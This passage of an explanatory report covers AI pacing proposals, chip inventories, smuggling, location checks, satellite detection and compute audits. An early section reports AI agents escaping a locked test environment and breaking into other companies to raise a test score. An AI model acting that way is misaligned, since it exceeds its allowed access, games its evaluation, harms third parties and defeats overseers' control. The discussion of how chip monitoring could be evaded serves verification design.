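# Slowing AI development by limiting computing power: chip monitoring, oversight of training runs and compute caps

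## What a moderate slowdown is and why it would work through computing power

A moderate slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate delay in reaching more capable AI systems, during which companies keep developing AI and people keep using it. Its advocates in 2026 call it "pacing". One way to achieve it is to limit computing power, or compute, which is the work that specialised chips do when companies build and operate AI models. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips running for months. A handful of firms make the chips, and the buildings that hold them can draw as much electricity as a town. A government that wanted to influence how fast AI improves would therefore have physical objects to count and limit, which is not true of most other inputs to AI.

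### How the idea reached mainstream policy

Calls to slow AI go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, but no leading company did. In July 2026 the idea came back, this time from inside the companies. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden"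 against the new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition, they added, made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that the option would exist if it were needed, but they did not ask for a pause. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did several founders of Anthropic. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,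 though it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Anthropic's chief executive dropped that conditional on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that somebody can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
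2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on the order, and expects some of the steps to be much harder than others. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, backed the essay within hours. Their public agreement required little of them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, pointed out that the companies could slow their own models at any time, but that competition, profit and the White House stood in the way of a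 joint slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. By the end of September, six companies had signed a voluntary White House Accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), but nobody had agreed to limit the pace of development.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

Slowing, pausing and stopping AI development are different policies, though press coverage often blurs them. Under a moderate slowdown, companies still train new models, but later or with less compute than they would choose. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably pursue what their developers intend) and build safeguards, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

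A pause stops the improvement of models for a time. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a pause in which the government would require companies to spend all of their compute on serving outside customers. Existing products would keep running and earning money, but no chips would be left to train a successor. The group regards this as a stopgap. Its other options include requiring a smaller share for customers, which would leave some compute for research. The same rule could therefore produce a slowdown or, if the required share is 100%, a pause.

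A ban forbids a class of AI system with no set end date. Most proposed bans target superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The broadest ban would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this would avoid one of the hardest problems, how to continue safety research on advanced systems while holding back all other development. That research is the main reason for wanting extra time.

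Supporters of restraint disagree about which of these policies is enough. In a sequel to his essay on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Under this proposal, they would resume only if negotiations fail, and then slowly. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore that a purely domestic slowdown cannot achieve it. Both estimates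 rest mostly on judgement, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system.

### The argument over slowing at all

The basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time, and each stage of development needs enough of that work to ensure that the next generation of systems will not cause a catastrophe. AI may come to do most of the work, but Carlsmith argues that the time it has to do so still matters. He thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", which means acquiring the ability to slow down, whether or not anyone uses it yet.

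Amodei gives two more reasons for acting now. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July break-in. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same flaws could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a slowdown because, he argues, the models of that time were too weak to deceive or hack, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so researchers could make use of the extra time. This is a good answer to the objection that a slowdown achieves only delay,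 but it depends on companies using the time for safety work.

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. A world that stopped AI by mistake could start again, she reasons, and people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters expect. A pseudonymous forum writer, wolajacy (2026), disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that current progress depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter" from which development would struggle to recover, and the writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The investment argument seems weaker against a moderate slowdown than against a pause, because companies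 would go on selling their products and releasing new ones.

Trump's objection is about China. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning to help with the risks and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about things that would not happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies have dismissed the company heads' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

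Some people who worry about the race also suspect the motives of the companies leading it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should police itself. His point doesn't weaken the case for slowing down, but it is a reason not to let the leading companies set the terms, and therefore to prefer limits that outsiders can measure.

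Carlsmith, who supports restraint on balance, gives a longer list of ways in which it could do harm:

- International limits may concentrate power over AI in very few hands.
- A badly judged agreement could give ground to authoritarian states.
- Clumsy rules might produce a political backlash without making anyone safer.
- Progress that builds up during a slowdown could arrive all at once afterwards, in a society that has had no chance to adapt. People in the field call such a backlog an "overhang".
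- Any delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, does not treat that as a small matter.

Competition is probably the most important practical objection, since a country that slows alone may give up the lead. Axios likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the race between states need not work that way. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and eventually 10 per cent if both hold back. The country does better to race if its rival is racing, since this lowers the risk a little and leads to a world the country prefers. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for being in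 charge.

If a government scores extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *v*, and a world of mutual restraint halfway between the last two, then racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Mutual restraint is worth more if *v* is above about 0.11. On these numbers, a government would prefer to race against a rival that was holding back only if it considered the rival's leadership almost as bad as extinction.

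Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both sides to race and also for both to hold back, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith adds that this logic fails if one player does not believe in the danger, and Trump's remarks in Ireland suggest that he does not. Even governments that do believe in it have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that nobody can check, and limiting compute is attractive largely because others can check whether the limits are being followed.

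### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models require. Examples include Google's TPU and the Nvidia H100, which is a common reference point for comparing chips. Almost all current models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of linked chips pass data through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Before committing to a large run, researchers carry out many smaller ones as experiments to learn which designs are worth the expense.

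Running a trained model is called inference. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but popular products serve so many people that the total is enormous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing. Companies also run models internally to write code, test ideas and generate training data. Capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, therefore includes a good deal of inference, which a rule covering only large training runs would miss.

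### From FLOP to chips

Many proposed rules give a limit in FLOP, whereas inspectors can count only chips and days. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, and the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice is called its utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent it does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290.

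The larger of these two runs would be much harder to hide from an inspector. An eight-chip H100 system draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the larger run takes some 37 megawatts before cooling and networking, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The smaller one takes 370 kilowatts and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Training for longer can make up for having fewer chips, but only up to a point. An owner of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors who know how many chips somebody has can therefore estimate the largest model that the owner could have trained by a given date, without seeing any of the code.

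President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. At the start of 2024, no publicly known model had reached that threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data, ideas or people

Besides compute, an AI model requires data, algorithms (the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues were the first to make the full case for governing compute instead, based on four properties. They rate each input as follows.

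| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Large computing clusters are *detectable* because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and grid connections. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of the building does not show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers.

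*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job also can't be used for another. Neither limit applies to ideas, since anyone can easily copy a method once researchers publish it. The US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm suggest how hard it is to control a published idea.

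The formula above relies on computing power being *quantifiable*. Chips can be counted, and their speed, memory and connections are known. A research team's talent cannot be measured in a comparable way, and free societies rightly restrict how far a government may track or direct scientists.

The *concentration of the supply chain* gives governments a few places to act. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre AI processors. This property is the most likely to weaken, because export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that the concentration could change.

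A model is much easier to control while it is being trained, because training needs a large cluster. Regulators could instead wait and control how people use the finished model, as they do with most products, but a finished model is a file. Somebody can copy, leak or steal it, and then run it on a small number of chips that would be very hard to find.

Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it is not a good measure of danger. A small specialised model can be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. The argument for limiting compute is that the alternatives are harder to see and harder to withhold.

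### Three instruments and how they depend on one another

Governments could use three main instruments to slow AI through compute. Chip monitoring tracks who holds AI chips, how many they hold and where. Oversight of training runs requires developers to declare large runs and, in stronger versions, to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before they continue. A compute cap sets a binding limit on the compute that a training run, a company or a country may use to make AI more capable.

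A compute cap depends on oversight, because it can't be enforced unless someone can tell how much training took place. Oversight in turn depends on knowing where the chips are. Suppose a company owns 58,000 H100s and declares half of them. Inspectors could watch the declared half perfectly for 100 days and find nothing wrong, while the other half completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

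## Finding and counting the world's AI chips

Inspectors could catch the company in that example only if they knew how many chips it owned. They could get that number from a global inventory of AI chips that listed who holds the chips, how many there are and which buildings they are in. People other than the owners would need to be able to check the inventory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, starts from the principle that if someone has enough computing power to break an agreement, that computing power must be supervised. (A GPU is the kind of processor that Nvidia sells for AI.) Supervision can fail in three ways: new chips can leave the supply chain unregistered, older chips can sit in places inspectors don't know about, and registered chips can be used for forbidden work. An inventory addresses the first two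 problems, but the third requires separate monitoring of how registered chips are used.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and concluded that authorities could register new chips today and could control registered chips, if necessary by cutting power to the building that houses them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet most of the proposed measures concern chips that inspectors already know about. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. Commercial secrecy and national sovereignty may well cause problems before any technical limit does.

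### How many chips there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through public sources, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to their owners. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China, about 5.5 per cent of the world total, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further investigation would account for many of these and leave roughly a million chips that nobody can trace.

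Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has traced only 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million, to specific facilities, although it looked only for very large sites and used only public information. A government with access to sales records and tax files should be able to locate many more.

The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are a tiny share of the world's chips. If the average chip is as powerful as an H100, an inventory that was 99 per cent complete would still miss about 200,000 chips, enough for seven such runs at once. The missing chips would matter only if one project had gathered many of them, but the inventory alone could not rule that out.

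The stock is also growing fast. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. Although old chips would then be a small share of the total, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues against registering only new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This objection is strong for the paper's own proposal, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It is weaker for a high cap, because exceeding 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would require collecting about 290,000 old H100s without anyone noticing.

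### Deciding which chips count

A register of AI chips needs a rule for which processors to count, because a register of every processor in the world would include phones and game consoles. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer the most detailed procedure for deciding this, as part of a draft treaty. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so the treaty is far stricter than a moderate slowdown would require. Its method of counting chips would work for either policy.

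The draft treaty measures chips by their computing power because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced processors. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that use different number formats, the treaty multiplies each chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 therefore scores 989 × 16 = 15,824.

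Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared building. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second joins them, or if they work together on a task. The rule would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would exceed it by accident. Owners of smaller sets could keep them where they are, as long as they did not pool them.

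Most schemes don't cover consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and say that researchers still need to establish whether large numbers of them could be used to break an agreement.

### Registering new chips

New chips are the easiest to count because they come from so few places. Besides making most of the advanced chips, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that these chips need. Under the treaty of Scher and colleagues, monitoring would run as follows:

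1. Monitors at the factories record the processors and the memory. Since every finished chip needs both, each count provides a check on the other.
2. They follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly into servers.
3. The register lists the type, quantity and location of the chips, how they connect to one another and, where possible, their serial numbers.
4. An owner who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
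5. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot write chips off and quietly repair them.

If monitors could not cover a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is outside many treaties, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip monitors could work there on similar terms.

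Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments as highly ready, meaning it faces no technological hurdle. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, and consider secret factories for frontier chips currently infeasible because such plants are too large and complex. If much smaller amounts of compute became dangerous, simpler factories might be enough to make the chips, but even then a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

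### Smuggling

Sales records identify the first buyer, who may not keep the chips. US export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers run a large trade in them, partly through companies in other countries. The size of this trade is a guide to how many chips a future register might miss.

Estimates of chip smuggling are poor. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, but do not explain how they got those figures. The top of the range is nearly as large as Epoch's count of China's entire stock.

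The evidence about money is somewhat better. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At the roughly $31,000 per H100 implied by the price above, $1 billion buys about 32,000 chips. This conversion is rough, because smugglers charge more than the list price and some of the chips were probably newer models. Still, three months of smuggling on that scale could supply enough chips for a training run of about 10^26 FLOP. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

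Prosecutors have brought some large cases. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, was indicted in March for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Three people were charged that month over $2.5 billion of AI chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If the allegations are true, a single network handled chips worth more than twice the *Financial Times* estimate.

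### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip that could report its own position would make smuggling much harder. The most discussed method uses the time that a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore no more than about 1,000 kilometres from it, and several servers in different countries can narrow the area further. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster.

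The method is weakest at confirming a chip's identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. The method also gives only the chip's general area. Companies may welcome this because it protects their secrets, and it is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China. But an inventory must also record which building the chip is in.

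People disagree about whether the technology is ready. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest rating, which is for technologies without a working prototype. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

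Some of the disagreement may come from people having different opponents in mind. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that less secure versions of the mechanism could be available within months, while one able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. The weaker version might be good enough against commercial smugglers, but it would not be enough for a treaty between the United States and China, where each government would suspect the other of tampering.

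These requirements come from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the text includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

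The version the committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The department could require location signals, or settle for audits at the customer's site or statements from the companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for by moving the chips. This seems right, and surprise visits would be an easy improvement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, warns that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the chips, a worry that does not apply to audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports,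 because officials could concentrate on the suspicious ones.

The Act would be a useful start on an inventory, but it would cover only chips that go abroad or change hands there, not those that American companies install at home.

### Bringing in the chips already sold

No factory monitor can register a chip that somebody bought three years ago. Scher and colleagues would begin with a legal duty to declare every cluster above the limit. Each government would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, and send inspectors where the two disagreed. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records and accompany large shipments. The work starts with the biggest clusters:

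| Deadline | Clusters larger than | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | Inspectors go to known data centres, which keep running |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | Authorities use sales records and interview the people who build and maintain data centres |
| Day 100 | 100 | Owners move small clusters into secure sites |
| Year 2 | 16 | Authorities search for the remainder |

This order makes sense because a small number of facilities hold most of the chips, and because the largest clusters could do forbidden work soonest. On the treaty's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

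The timetable looks optimistic. The Day 1 target is achievable only if governments have located the large sites before the agreement takes effect. The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the timetable allows up to two years for the smallest. A moderate slowdown with a higher limit could leave out the last row of the timetable, and perhaps the last two, which account for most of the difficulty.

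To keep later inspections manageable, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared, guarded data centres. Their owners would keep legal ownership of the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips from owners who did not want to take part, or offer cheap electricity to those who did. Barnett and colleagues rate this consolidation as only moderately ready, partly because secure buildings may not have enough space and constructing more would take longer than 100 days.

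To keep the count current, countries would update the register at least every 90 days, and inspectors would visit to compare it with the chips in the racks. Cameras could watch the doors between visits. The treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. None of this requires new inventions, but inspectors do need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a company's staff could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

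### Searching for undeclared sites

The table lists the strengths and gaps of several methods investigators can use to look for undeclared buildings. The high and low readiness ratings come from Barnett and colleagues, who did not rate satellite images or electricity records.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Who bought chips, and how many | Resale, smuggling and often the building | High |
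| Satellite and thermal images | Large cooling plants, substations and waste heat | Most small sites, and what the chips are doing | In use now |
| Electricity records | Heavy demand that hardly changes between day and night | Sites with their own generators | Usable where power companies cooperate |
| Location checks on chips | The general area of a chip | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key | Low |
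| On-site inspection | The type and number of chips in a building | Buildings that inspectors do not know about | High |
| Intelligence | Secret purchases, projects and staff | Small or well-isolated projects | High |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that insiders know about | Projects whose staff stay silent | High |

Satellites work well on large sites because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing it takes visible cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a searcher would see at three sizes. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, although the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents,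 the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

They therefore estimate that satellite detection becomes unreliable below around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that their evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one program that classifies buildings in satellite images, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better. Scher and colleagues independently judge that agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, and that it is uncertain whether they can find sites with 1,000.

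Electricity records have the same problem. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate misses many Chinese and private facilities. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but they would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other plants that run day and night. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

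All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A state could bury or disguise it, and could keep it out of the electricity records by generating power there. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but they only work from nearby, so they cannot be used to search a whole country.

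Even a secret project would find it harder to hide its people than its heat, because it needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers very useful to foreign inspectors at every cluster size, which is true of few other methods. The US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, as Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The bill would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information produced, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). It concerns smuggling, but a chip agreement could use the same kind of reward. The reward would probably work less well in China, where an informant would risk far more.

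### Why a lower cap is harder to verify

The lower the cap, the smaller the building that inspectors must find. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days on 29,000 H100s would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling and about 40 megawatts with a modest allowance for cooling, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A smaller run over the same period would need proportionally fewer chips and less power.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power, with cooling | Chance of finding the site from outside |
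|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Doubtful |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Very poor |

Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^24. Lowering the cap also increases the number of organizations that could break it. Only governments and large companies can afford 29,000 H100s, which would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price. The 290 chips for the smallest run would cost about $9 million, which many universities and start-ups can afford.

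These figures make hidden training runs look slightly easier to detect than they are. They assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, at 50 per cent. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need only about 12,000 chips and 16 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work per watt. A developer could also avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. On the original assumptions, 10,000 H100s, which is at the limit of satellite detection, would complete the run in about 290 days.

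Better algorithms will also make clusters harder to find. As methods improve, a government has to lower the cap to keep holding back a given capability, and inspectors have to find smaller buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have historically improved by a factor of three per year. At that rate, the 29,000-chip cluster in today's example would shrink to about 1,100 chips in three years, and satellites would no longer be much use for finding it.

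### Training across many small sites

Every practical inventory exempts small clusters, since no authority can visit each office with a few servers. Distributed training can exploit this exemption by dividing one training run among separate sites, which work independently and periodically exchange model updates over a network. Slow connections leave the chips idle some of the time, but each site can be small enough to be exempt.

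If the rules exempted clusters of up to 1,000 H100s, 29 exempt sites could together complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, assuming they lost no efficiency by splitting the work. Each would draw 1.4 megawatts, and none would appear on the register. With an exemption of 16 chips, the same run would take about 1,800 sites, which would be very hard to organise in secret. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 18 sites, so the exemption has to shrink along with the cap.

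The treaty's definition of a cluster is meant to cover this. Chips that work together on a task count as one cluster even if they are in different cities, so the arrangement would be illegal without a declaration. The limit on memory restricts the size of the model that an exempt site can hold. Neither rule helps inspectors find the sites, and they could slow the connections only out of data centres they know about.

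Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. They warn that facilities with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites. A register that began at the factory would count chips wherever their owners later put them, even if they were spread across many sites. Investigators would have to rely on old sales records to trace chips sold before the register existed, and smuggled chips may not have any records that lead to their present owner.

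## Checking what declared chips are used for

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still doesn't know what the chips are doing. An H100 can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, and look the same from outside. A moderate slowdown restricts one of these uses and allows the other, so inspectors must be able to tell them apart. In this respect it is harder to verify than a complete halt, where inspectors would only need to confirm that the machines were off.

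Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the task into two checks. Auditors must confirm that the work they can see matches what the owner reported, and rule out hidden work. Their methods depend on what the owner will show them. A company can open its records to auditors who promise confidentiality, but a government that suspects its rival of spying will not open its records to that rival's inspectors, so they need evidence that reveals as little as possible.

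### Auditing a company that opens its records

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an audit called verified compute allocation disclosure. A company would report how it used its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland argues that nearly every other plan for a slowdown needs something similar. For instance, a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model achieves little if the company can run the model on unmonitored chips.

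The company first logs every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agents that the job started and to the agent that started it. An auditor can use these links to follow a chain of automated work. For customer requests, the log includes the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), usually the transcript, and whether the output is later used for training.

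Some customers do not allow the company to keep transcripts. The log then shows how much work the chips did for them but not what the work was, so the company could disguise its own research as work for such a customer. Auditors would need other evidence that the customer was real, such as payments.

The simplest way to cheat is to leave jobs out of the log. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has can catch this with a balance:

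chips × hours = logged work + idle time + unexplained time

A company with 1 million H100s has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it deletes a job from its records, those hours are left unaccounted for. It would hide the job better by listing the chips as idle, a category that Dean and Larsen use for spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. In their example, idle chips make up 7 per cent of the total, which would be 70,000 chips at this company. Electricity meters could reveal the false listing, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

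### Converting and classifying the work

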